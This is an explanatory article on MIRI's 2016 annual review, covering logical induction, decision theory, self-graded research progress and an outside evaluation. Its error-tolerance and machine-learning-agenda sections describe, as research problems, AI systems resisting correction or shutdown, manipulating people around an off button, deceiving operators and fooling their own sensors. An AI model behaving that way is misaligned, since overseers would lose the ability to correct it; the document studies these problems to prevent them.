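# MIRI's "2016 in Review": Logical Induction, Self-Graded Progress and Fundraising

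## The review and the research programme it reports on

*2016 in Review* is an annual report of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In 2016 MIRI worked mainly on the mathematics of aligning advanced AI, which means making very capable AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. Malo Bourgon, the institute's chief operating officer, published the review on MIRI's blog on 28 March 2017. It is the fourth in a yearly series that began with a review of 2013. Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, wrote the first two, and Bourgon took over with the review of 2015.

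Bourgon begins with research, and for each of five areas gives a grade for the year's progress alongside the grade MIRI had predicted. The main news is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A section on research support covers workshops, talks and collaborations. Another, on general activities, covers administrative hires, press coverage and policy work, including a committee on advanced AI that Bourgon co-chaired for the engineers' association IEEE. The rest covers fundraising ($2,285,200 for the year) and goals still outstanding from 2015 and 2016.

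MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's August 2016 strategy update that its primary goal since 2013 had been technical progress on alignment, and that nearly everything else it did served that goal. Soares became executive director in 2015. That year the research team grew from three people to six, according to Malo Bourgon's review of 2015, so much of the work in the 2016 review comes from people who had recently joined.

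### Why start with theory

MIRI released its first technical agenda as an overview paper in December 2014 and six supporting papers on the main problem areas, several of which came out in early 2015. In 2016 it retitled the agenda to distinguish it from a second one then in preparation, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The overview paper, now titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), poses three challenges for anyone who builds a smarter-than-human system: making it reliably pursue the goals it has, giving it good goals, and making it cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes.

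Soares and Fallenstein argue that testing alone cannot justify trust in such a system. In their example, two researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by mutation and selection, to build an oscillator. The algorithm turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. It could not have found that solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. A more intelligent system will find more such shortcuts, and some could be catastrophic, so its designers need a reason to expect good behaviour in situations they never tried. Soares and Fallenstein hold that this requires an exact statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve.

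MIRI explains its agent foundations agenda by analogy with chess. Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. No computer can build the full tree, but a programmer without the idea of it would find it hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. The agenda is an attempt to supply the same sort of idea for general intelligence.

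The analogy shows more clearly that such theory is useful than that safety depends on it. Chess already had rules and a definition of checkmate, and much of MIRI's agenda is a search for their equivalents. Soares and Fallenstein also concede that application has often come before theory, and that a better theory of reasoning might help people build powerful systems as well as safe ones. They reply that flawed methods may be good enough to produce a superintelligent system but not to align it, in which case ordinary AI research could stop before developing the theory that safety requires. People who expect engineers to make systems safe by studying and repairing them as they build them will not accept this, and most disagreement about the agenda's value is about this point.

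### The five graded areas

**Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction.** Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that logic settles but the reasoner has not had time to work out. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a box containing a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A person may know every part of the machine and still be unable to tell which chute the ball will take. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty because it assumes a reasoner who knows all the consequences of every hypothesis.

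Bourgon grades this problem together with naturalized induction, which is learning about a world that contains the learner. Ray Solomonoff's classic 1964 model separates the learner from the world. The learner receives one bit at a time from outside, considers every computable environment, and favours the simplest ones that fit. A program that runs inside the world should consider only worlds that contain it, and nobody had worked out which those are or how to weigh them. Such a program also cannot compute everything its hypotheses imply, which connects the two problems. Apart from logical induction, the year's main work here was Vanessa Kosoy's theory of optimal estimators, which defines the best feasible approximation to a quantity that is infeasible to compute.

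**Decision theory** is the study of which available action is best, given an agent, a world and some preferences. The obvious method is to work out what would happen under each action and pick the one with the best result. This requires some sense in which a deterministic program "would" have acted differently, even though it will in fact take only one action.

MIRI prefers functional decision theory, and Soares and Levinstein (2017) argue for it over two older theories in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Evidential decision theory favours the action that would be the best news, while causal decision theory favours the one with the best effects. In the title problem, Death tells an agent that he will come for her tomorrow. She values her life at $1,000 and can stay in Damascus or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, but Death, a perfect predictor, fixed his destination yesterday. If she reasons causally,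 the surer she is that she will stay, the better fleeing looks, and vice versa. Her deliberation settles at a 50.05% chance of staying, and on Soares and Levinstein's reading she then tosses a coin with that bias. She dies either way, and almost half the time she has also paid the $1 to flee.

An evidential reasoner sensibly stays in Damascus, but responds wrongly to a blackmail letter. An honest and accurate predictor sends a demand for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: your house has no termites and you will pay, or it has termites, at a cost of $1,000,000, and you will not pay. Once the letter arrives, paying is strong evidence that the house has no termites, so the evidential reasoner pays, although the money does nothing about termites. A functional reasoner treats her decision procedure as a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results wherever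 that function operates, in her own head or in a predictor's model of her, so she stays in Damascus and ignores the letter.

The theory has an acknowledged gap. It requires the agent to ask what would follow if a fixed function gave an output that it does not give. In *New paper* (2017), the post announcing the paper, MIRI compared this to asking how the world would look if a different number were the largest in the set {1, 2, 3}. Bourgon's claim that functional decision theory "systematically outperforms" its rivals also depends on how performance is measured. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a related case in which a predictor has put a million dollars in one box only for people it expects to leave $1,000 in another. Those who leave the $1,000 usually end up rich. Yet anyone already facing the boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, so Schwarz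 considers that the rational choice. MIRI judges rationality by winnings, but a causal decision theorist can agree that people who leave the $1,000 usually end up richer and still reject that test. Levinstein and Soares (2020) published a revised version of the paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, in *The Journal of Philosophy*, and its abstract no longer calls the counterexamples to the older theories "fatal".

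Under decision theory, Bourgon also lists a method by Andrew Critch for two parties who want one machine to act for both. The economist John Harsanyi had recommended maximising a fixed weighted sum of the members' utilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves that this fails when the parties disagree about facts. For example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure that the tint will be green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 from an even split, but no fixed weighting yields that policy.

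Critch's theorem gives a rule that does. The machine multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party had given to what the machine then observes. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, their weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1 after the machine sees a red tint. A whole cake for Alice now scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and a split scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20. The machine therefore favours whoever made the better predictions, in effect settling a bet that both parties were glad to make.

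The result is only a beginning as a guide to negotiation. It characterises bargains that can't be improved for one side without making the other worse off, and a machine that ignores Bob meets that standard. It also assumes that each party knows what the other believes, and it does nothing to stop them from misreporting. Desai, Critch and Russell developed the work further in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

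**Vingean reflection**, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how to reason about, and trust, an agent at least as capable as oneself, such as one's own successor. An agent that designs a smarter version of itself cannot check beforehand everything the new version will do, because if it could, the new version would not be smarter. It has to rely on general grounds, and the natural argument is that my successor reasons as I do and my reasoning is sound, so my successor's reasoning is sound too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so an agent using such a system cannot prove that a successor relying on the same system is sound. MIRI had meant to give the area little attention in 2016, until logical induction turned out to help.

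**Error tolerance** is the problem of designing AI systems that stay correctable when their designers have made mistakes. By default, a system with the wrong goal has a reason to resist being corrected, because correction would defeat that goal. Researchers study a toy version in which an agent has an off button. They look for preferences that make the agent shut down when someone presses the button, but give it no incentive to press the button or protect it.

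*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* criticises one proposal for making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button. In the proposal, a hidden mechanism jams the button with some tiny probability ε and presses it with the same probability. The agent cares about its ordinary goal only in worlds where the button jams, and about shutting down only in worlds where the mechanism presses it. Pushing the button by hand makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no motive to interfere. But it disregards the remaining probability, 1 − 2ε, which covers almost everything that will happen. It will accept foolish bets, because it acts as if the state of the button had nothing to do with whether humans tried to press it. It also plans for worlds in which people press a jammed button, see it fail and resort to bombs, and it would manipulate them to prevent that. The post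 offers no repair and expresses doubt that one exists. This negative result is clear, and it rules out a whole way of building indifference to the button.

**Value specification.** The problem is to give an AI system the goals its designers intend. A system with the goal of curing cancer might kidnap test subjects, and making it more intelligent would not prevent this. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to people, who understand that sex evolved for reproduction but still use contraceptives. Nobody can write down human intentions in full, so the system must learn them from examples, which may mislead it. Given scenes of happy people labelled "good", it might conclude that scenes of smiling animatronic dolls are also good.

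Under this heading Bourgon lists posts by Jessica Taylor and Ryan Carey on online learning, in which a system repeatedly makes a prediction, receives a loss and adjusts. In *Online Learning 1*, the learner has a panel of experts that each propose a correction to its prediction. The learner chooses the prediction that the panel's weighted corrections would leave unchanged, then shifts weight towards the experts whose corrections would have helped. In the long run, no expert's corrections would have improved the learner's average result by much. But finding the right prediction may take an impractical amount of computation, and a commenter noted that Blum and Mansour had introduced a very similar idea in 2007.

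The later posts are about catastrophes. The usual guarantees in this field weaken as the gap between the best and worst outcomes grows, so they are of little use when the worst outcome is a disaster. *Online Learning 2* gives the system an exploration phase before deployment, in which it can select catastrophic actions harmlessly, for instance in simulation. *Online learning 3 adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* recasts the task as learning against an adversary, because the earlier model assumed a fixed distribution of examples and a clear separation between exploration and deployment. All this work concerns how a system learns from feedback. Obtaining feedback that reflects human values is a separate and arguably harder problem.

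### The machine learning agenda

MIRI's second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS), also focused on error tolerance and value specification. MIRI (2016) announced it in May and expected Taylor, Critch and Patrick LaVictoire, half of the research team, to spend most of their time on it for at least a year. From July, MIRI planned to give it about half of its research effort. AAMLS assumes that advanced AI will resemble present-day machine learning, whereas the 2014 agenda takes no position on when or how such systems will arrive. MIRI adopted the assumption as a hypothesis worth exploring, after fairly simple neural networks had proved surprisingly powerful for several years.

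Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight topics. Three of them keep a human involved:

- *Inductive ambiguity identification* would have a system notice when its training data leave a question open, and ask. A classifier that has seen one army's tanks only in sunshine and the other's only under cloud may have learned nothing except brightness.
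- *Robust human imitation* aims at systems that do a difficult task as a person would.
- *Informed oversight* aims at systems that help a person judge their work, for example by revealing that a story they wrote is plagiarised.

The other five are for systems that act more on their own:

- *Generalizable environmental goals* concern the world itself, so that a system asked for a strawberry in the room cannot satisfy itself by fooling its own camera.
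- *Conservative concepts* exclude freak cases. A machine that has studied a hundred burritos should not start making minuscule ones because they are cheaper.
- *Impact measures* penalise side effects, such as demolishing the neighbours' houses for building materials.
- *Mild optimization* means stopping once the result is good enough.
- *Averting instrumental incentives* means removing a system's reasons to deceive its operators, gather resources or avoid shutdown.

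Taylor and colleagues reject any solution that would work only while the system doesn't know some discoverable fact, because a more capable system would discover it. This standard separates AAMLS from much applied work of the time, though AAMLS overlaps with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published the same summer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which introduced AAMLS, agent foundations begins with the long-term problems that people understand least, and "Concrete Problems" begins with those that apply most readily to existing systems. AAMLS lies between them, and MIRI hoped it would attract machine learning researchers who had little use for mathematical logic.

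The year's events served the same purpose. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford ran a month-long colloquium series on robust and beneficial AI, with eighteen talks and three weekend workshops. MIRI also held six other research workshops, three for each agenda. Two papers with MIRI connections appeared at UAI, a leading conference on uncertainty in AI. "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" shows how agents that reason about equally powerful agents can avoid paradox and come close to equilibrium in repeated games. "Safely Interruptible Agents", by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, a MIRI research associate, is about learning systems that do not learn to resist interruption. Bourgon had already listed both as research from 2015, and the papers on Death in Damascus and on negotiation did not come out until 2017, so the work named in the review spans about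 three years.

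## Logical induction, the main result of the year

If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, a claim must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. An ideal probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, it must give every provable sentence probability 1, even before anyone has found a proof.

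The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950. Later writers proposed suspending the rule until the reasoner has proved that one claim implies the other, but this does not settle which probabilities to use in the meantime. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues offer what they call a partial solution.

According to MIRI's review, the result grew out of work that Scott Garrabrant led in late 2015, which appeared in two papers in April 2016. That work split logical uncertainty into the subproblems of respecting logical relations and learning from statistics.

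*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant, Fallenstein, Demski and Soares, deals with logical relations and sets three conditions on a reasoner's probabilities over time. The probability of a contradiction must approach 0. In any easily generated list where each sentence implies the next, the probabilities must converge. In any series of triples where exactly one sentence in each triple is true, the sum of the three probabilities must approach 1. Together these conditions guarantee full consistency in the limit, but they still allow a reasoner to give 50% to "this distant digit of π is a 7" and 50% to its denial, when 10% and 90% would be sensible.

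*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, deals with a statistical problem: in mathematics, the answer to a question may come arbitrarily late, and many predictions may depend on the same answer. Suppose the first sentence on a list is true or false depending on whether one distant digit of π is even, the next ten are all true or all false depending on another digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A probability of 50% is right for every sentence, but the proportion of true sentences so far never stops swinging back and forth, so on most days the reasoner looks badly calibrated. A fairer test uses only sentences spaced widely enough that each answer could be known before the next prediction.

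Satisfying both demands with one method is hard. If each probability is based only on the track record of similar sentences, the probabilities of related sentences may be inconsistent with each other. Adjusting them to be consistent moves them away from what the track records support. Garrabrant then found a single condition that satisfies both demands.

### The criterion

The condition adapts an old argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by showing that anyone whose betting odds break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This standard is too strict for mathematical claims because, as the philosopher Ellery Eells observed, a bookmaker can win by knowing just one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant and colleagues keep the argument but limit the bookmaker's computing power.

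The model divides time into days. On day n, a *deductive process* outputs a list of theorems Dₙ, which grows over time. For example, Dₙ could be everything provable in standard arithmetic in at most n characters. Each day the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ, and must buy and sell shares of φ at that price. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.75 amounts to a probability of 75%.

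A *trader* is a strategy for buying and selling shares in response to the prices so far. A trader is efficiently computable if some program can write out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A trader's orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price cannot abruptly switch it from buying to selling.

To value a trader's holdings before the proofs are in, Garrabrant and colleagues use *plausible worlds*. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. Let Tᵢ be the trader's net purchases on day i, including the cash it paid or received, and let W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) be what all its trades to date are worth in world W. The trader *exploits* the prices if the set

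{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not above. In other words, its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum, while its possible gains eventually exceed any sum. The *logical induction criterion* is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices P₁, P₂, … relative to the deductive process. A computable sequence of prices that meets it is a logical inductor.

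Plausible worlds matter because some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proof would price provability instead of truth. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but cannot prove either one alone. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" appears on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, and the criterion counts the gain even though neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved.

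Suppose two sentences that cannot both be true are priced at 0.70 and 0.60. A trader sells one share of each and collects $1.30. It will owe at most $1.00, so it gains at least $0.30, and after a hundred such trades it is at least $30 ahead. But until the deductive process has ruled out that both sentences are true, some plausible world has the trader owing $2.00, a loss of $0.70. The trader can limit this risk by selling one pair and waiting until that possibility is ruled out before selling another. It then never risks more than 70 cents, and its profits would have no limit if the mispricing continued forever, so a logical inductor's prices must change. This strategy doesn't depend on which sentence is true, or even on what the sentences mean.

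A second example concerns digits of π so far out that no trader can compute them in time. The nth digit is too easy to compute, so Garrabrant and colleagues use the digit whose position is given by the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. Let the nth sentence state that this digit is a 7. If the price stayed at 5 cents, a trader could keep buying, limiting how many unsettled shares it held because the answers take so long to arrive. About one share in ten pays $1, so it would gain about 5 cents a share on average. At 15 cents, it could profit by selling. Traders can't profit this way if the price is near 10 cents, so the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. Each sentence's price later moves to $0 or $1 when the deductive process reaches the answer. This assumes that no efficient rule can pick out digits that are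 more likely than others to be 7s, which seems likely but hasn't been proved.

### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process by giving an algorithm that computes one. On each day it does the following:

1. It lists the traders. It goes through all pairs of a program and a time limit, and cuts a program off when its time runs out. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on the list, and on day n the algorithm uses the first n entries.
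2. It caps their budgets. Each trader gets copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. The algorithm shrinks a copy's trades whenever they could take its losses past its budget in some plausible world. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so at least one of its copies can trade without interference.
3. It combines all the copies into one firm, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights the whole firm can lose at most $2, yet it receives a fixed fraction of whatever any copy gains. If any trader exploits the prices, the firm does too.
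4. It looks for prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. Imagine adjusting a set of trial prices by adding to each the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, without going below 0 or above 1. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm either ignores a sentence, buys it for $1 or sells it for $0, and none of these can make a profit. The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to this ideal that the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

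The firm therefore gains at most $1 over all days combined, so it does not exploit the prices. It follows from the third step that no trader exploits them either.

The theorems affect the algorithm only through the traders' budgets. They arrive without explanation, as a series of facts such as "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", and everything else comes from competition among the traders.

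The fourth step also shows why traders must respond continuously to prices. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If a trader bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above, the market could not settle at any price. A continuous trader does nothing at some price between those where it buys and those where it sells, so the market can settle there. Over a series of such sentences, the price approaches 50 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below.

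### What the criterion guarantees

*Logical Induction* lists seventeen properties that people have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm for two of them, computability and resistance to efficient exploitation, and proved that ten others follow. This is the best evidence that the criterion captures something general about good reasoning, since they did not have to build in those ten separately.

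Most of the proofs show that a trader could profit if the property failed. Prices converge, for example, because otherwise a trader could buy a sentence each time its price dipped and sell each time it rose. In the limit the prices are also coherent, meaning they form a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with the axioms. Abram Demski had already achieved coherence in the limit with a different algorithm in 2012.

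The advance was in how early the prices become accurate. A program might always output 0, 1 or 2, without any general proof that it does, and take vastly longer to run on each new input. The claim for any one input can be proved by running the program. If the price of the nth claim on day n kept falling well short of $1, a trader could buy a share, wait for the run to finish, collect $1 and start again. The price on day n must therefore approach $1, even if the run ends millions of days later. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how G. H. Hardy, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas, began to trust the rest.

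The prices are also calibrated in the long run. If a series of decidable sentences keeps getting prices near 0.80, then about 80% of those sentences are true, provided that the proportion settles. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. If arithmetic is consistent, the sentence stating its consistency is an example. The inductor's price for "no proof shorter than f(n) symbols leads to a contradiction" approaches 1 for any computable function f, however fast it grows, but the price of the unrestricted claim does not.

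One of the remaining properties comes from the logician Haim Gaifman, who wanted a reasoner to become certain of a general law as it sees all of the law's instances. No computable method can do this and also be coherent in the limit.

### Self-trust and Vingean reflection

Because of Gödel's theorem, a reasoner that relies on proof alone cannot establish, for every φ, "if I prove φ, then φ is true". Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter conference version of the 2016 paper, explain how a logical inductor avoids the obstacle. They replace proof with high confidence and look for something like this:

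P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

If such a reasoner learns that it will later give φ a probability above 95%, it gives φ at least about 95% now. This is a stronger condition than expecting no change on average, which a reasoner can do without trusting its later judgement. For example, a reasoner might give φ 50% and be certain that it will later work out whether φ is true and then believe the opposite. Its expected later probability would still be 50%.

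The condition is false if the threshold is exact, and it should be. Let φ be the sentence "my later probability for φ will be below p". Anyone told that the later probability will exceed p can conclude that φ is false. The theorem therefore makes the threshold gradual, so that the condition counts as partly met over a small range just above p. If p is 0.5, an inductor gives this φ a probability near 0 conditional on its later probability being exactly 0.5, but about 0.5 conditional only on the later probability being extremely close to 0.5.

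This bears on Vingean reflection because the inductor trusts a later reasoner whose calculations it cannot yet do, and the delay between the two can grow exponentially. It bases this trust on a record of success rather than a proof of soundness. MIRI had seen no major advance in the area since about late 2012. It reports that logical induction solved several outstanding "tiling" problems, which concern agents that would approve of successors like themselves.

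The theorem covers less than the original problem. It concerns one inductor at two different times, whereas an agent might build a successor with a new design. It also covers only beliefs, and an agent that trusts its successor's beliefs may still have reason to worry about the successor's goals.

### Limits

Nearly all the guarantees are about what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are changed to zero, so meeting the criterion doesn't guarantee anything about the prices on a particular day.

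A better algorithm could not supply a general deadline either. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the sentence's price must stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is provable. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking the price against these deadlines. The search would eventually find a proof if the sentence is provable, and otherwise the price would eventually miss a deadline, because an unprovable sentence's limiting price is below 1. But no program can decide what is provable in arithmetic. The existing algorithm is also impractical because it finds its prices by brute force, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its runtime "abysmal".

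Other gaps matter for agents that have to act. Nobody can direct the algorithm to work on a particular conjecture, or on whatever is relevant to a decision. It also doesn't solve the open problem in functional decision theory of how to reason from a false premise. In 1993 a mathematician could explain what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, strict logic allows anything to follow from that premise. An inductor's prices before such a proof arrives may well support reasonable answers, but Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved this.

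The researchers respond to the charge of impracticality by saying that people should compare logical induction with Solomonoff's method of prediction, which no computer can run. That method has still been useful in theory, and its basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising complexity is common in machine learning. Logical induction differs in that its experts see the combined forecast and profit from correcting its flaws, so each can contribute one small piece of logical knowledge without predicting anything. The researchers hope that designers of AI systems will one day be able to relate their shortcuts to an ideal of this kind, which would give them better reason to trust those shortcuts.

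The comparison holds up well in theory. The limiting prices give any finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's method gives it, and they handle arithmetic better. But the success of one impractical ideal doesn't show that another will be useful. Garrabrant and colleagues had suggested, but not run, a test that would take a narrow domain and a set of simple, fast traders, find approximate prices by standard methods, and check whether those prices follow logical patterns.

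### Optimal estimators and later work

Kosoy's optimal estimators start from computational complexity theory. A logical inductor assigns a probability to every sentence of a language and keeps improving these probabilities indefinitely. Kosoy instead takes a particular family of hard questions, each with some probability of coming up, and calls a fast program optimal if no other fast program has an appreciably smaller average error. This ties the idea more closely to a fixed limit on computation, but it does not by itself provide one reasoner for all of mathematics.

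In the 2017 version of *Logical Induction*, which leaves out the proofs, Garrabrant and colleagues also concede that the way their inductor updates its probabilities is "not very transparent". The algorithm shows that good prices exist but gives little idea of how a particular piece of evidence should change a particular belief.

MIRI began applying the framework to decision theory in 2016, and theorists elsewhere have since taken it up. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls it "Garrabrant induction" and the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites it in work on a different idealisation, based on a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself.

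*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, introduces logical induction through programs that can read each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. If FairBot doesn't find a proof in the limited time it has, it cannot act on strong evidence that falls short of proof. A logical inductor would give it a probability that the other program will cooperate, which it could act on.

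## How MIRI and outside reviewers graded the research

Bourgon's grades compare MIRI's progress in 2016 with what Nate Soares had predicted. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) numbers the scale as limited (1), weak-to-modest (2), modest (3), modest-to-strong (4) and sizable (5). The largest single result in an area sets the grade, so ten modest results earn the same 3 as one. This suits a search for major insights, but it suits an area like error tolerance less well, because a useful year there may consist of ruling out several bad proposals.

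The table gives the predicted grade and then the achieved grade for each year. The achieved grades for 2017 come from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018).

| Research area | 2015: predicted, achieved | 2016: predicted, achieved | 2017: predicted, achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3, 5 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Decision theory | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
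| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Value specification | 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

The 2016 predictions missed by 1.2 points on average, compared with 0.8 in both 2015 and 2017. These averages are only a rough guide because the scale ranks results without fixing the distance between grades. MIRI warns that three "limited" scores do not amount to one "modest" score.

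Even so, repeating the 2015 grades would have predicted 2016 better than Soares did, with an average error of 0.4. His errors were in the areas where he expected change. MIRI had made Vingean reflection a lower priority, and he expected less from it, but it improved. MIRI had also planned more work on error tolerance and value specification. He expected each to rise by two grades, but error tolerance did not change and value specification rose by one.

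Soares's correct prediction of a 5 for logical uncertainty is weak evidence of foresight. He made his predictions privately in early 2016 but published them only in August, in MIRI's strategy update. In the same post, MIRI promised "a sizable new logical uncertainty result" as soon as it had finished writing it up. Soares doesn't seem to have adjusted his predictions to fit that result, since he left Vingean reflection at 1 and its grade later rose to 4 because of logical induction. But MIRI also awarded the grades, so nobody outside MIRI checked either the predictions or the grades.

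A public statement Soares made in 2015 provides better evidence. He named five large open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In MIRI's online question-and-answer session in October 2016, he judged that logical induction was serious progress on two of the five, and maybe three (MIRI 2016). He was still grading his own institute's work, but this time he had published the target before anyone had the result.

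### The shortfalls and the later grades

MIRI's review gives two reasons for the weak year in error tolerance and value specification. Work on both was still very preliminary, and the team did less research than planned from the middle of the year, partly because it was writing up results and proposals. When asked in the October session about MIRI's biggest mistake of the past year, Soares said it had probably spent too much time on write-ups. He thought the AAMLS agenda and *Logical Induction* were important to get right, but that MIRI could have written less and faster. MIRI planned to spend less time on papers in 2017.

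Soares suggested another possible mistake. When Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, was evaluating MIRI's research, he explained the reasoning behind the research badly because he overestimated how many concepts they shared. The two mistakes call for different remedies. Several of Open Philanthropy's reviewers could not tell why MIRI worked on the problems it did, and fewer papers would help them only if MIRI used the time to explain itself more plainly.

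For 2017, Soares predicted a 1 for both error tolerance and value specification. He expected fewer new public results overall, and MIRI was starting exploratory research it intended to keep private at least until late that year. The grades exclude work that MIRI does not expect to publish soon, so from 2017 they cover a smaller part of its work. Vingean reflection again beat a prediction of 1 by three grades.

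When MIRI published the 2017 grades in March 2018, Scott Garrabrant had taken over making the predictions and had regrouped the research. Most work on Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification now came under "robust delegation", which is about building capable agents that people can trust with a task. In the merged category, the 2016 prediction was 3 and the grade was 4. That one-point error replaced separate errors of three, two and one, and the average error for the year fell from 1.2 to about 0.3. MIRI warned readers that the new categories made its 2016 predictions look better than they were, and also gave the figures in the old categories.

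In its review of 2017, which came out that November, MIRI (2018) used the merged figures without repeating the warning. It also listed the 2016 prediction for logical uncertainty, by then part of "embedded world-models", as 3, though its earlier posts all give 5. This is probably a copying error, since 3 is the correct figure for 2015 and appears on the line above. The lower figure makes the 2016 result look like a surprise, although Soares had predicted it.

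By then the researchers who had been working on AAMLS had moved on to other projects. MIRI still regarded the agenda's problems as highly important but had found them "less obviously tractable" than those of its other agendas. This left a gap in MIRI's plans, because MIRI (2016), in a discussion of its October 2016 fundraising appeal, had described AAMLS as work for a pessimistic scenario in which advanced AI comes soon and its designers understand it little better than researchers understood deep learning in 2016. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought that MIRI's older agenda, agent foundations, was especially unlikely to help in much the same scenario.

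### Open Philanthropy's evaluation

Open Philanthropy reviewed five results from the previous eighteen months that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy, having asked for a selection that favoured newer staff. The five were *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, the two precursors of logical induction; logical induction itself; a draft of Vanessa Kosoy's work on optimal estimators; and *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, a 2015 paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. Four of them were about logical uncertainty and none was about decision theory. AAMLS was too new to assess.

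Technical advisers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei took part. Two of them read each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Logical induction, the result behind MIRI's highest grade for 2016, got the least scrutiny and no external review. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and reviewed it.

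Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing all five results to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress on agent foundations and, with less confidence, that the agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research it might fund. Some advisers thought a version of the research could be very valuable if someone pursued it effectively.

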